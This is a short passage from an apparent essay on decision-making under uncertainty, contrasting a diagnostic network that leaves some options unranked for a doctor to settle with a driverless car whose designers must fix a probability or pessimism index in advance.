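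Defenders also reject the demand for a complete ranking of options. Denœux's review notes that one can question whether a decision-maker must be able to compare every pair, and leave some pairs incomparable for lack of information. This makes sense for a network that advises a doctor. The network can report that its evidence doesn't settle whether to treat or wait, and the doctor can complete the ranking. The doctor may know the patient's history, the share of malignant cases at the clinic, and how much the patient dreads surgery. A driverless car that must decide within half a second whether to brake can't hand the decision to anyone, so its designers must choose a probability or an index of pessimism in advance.
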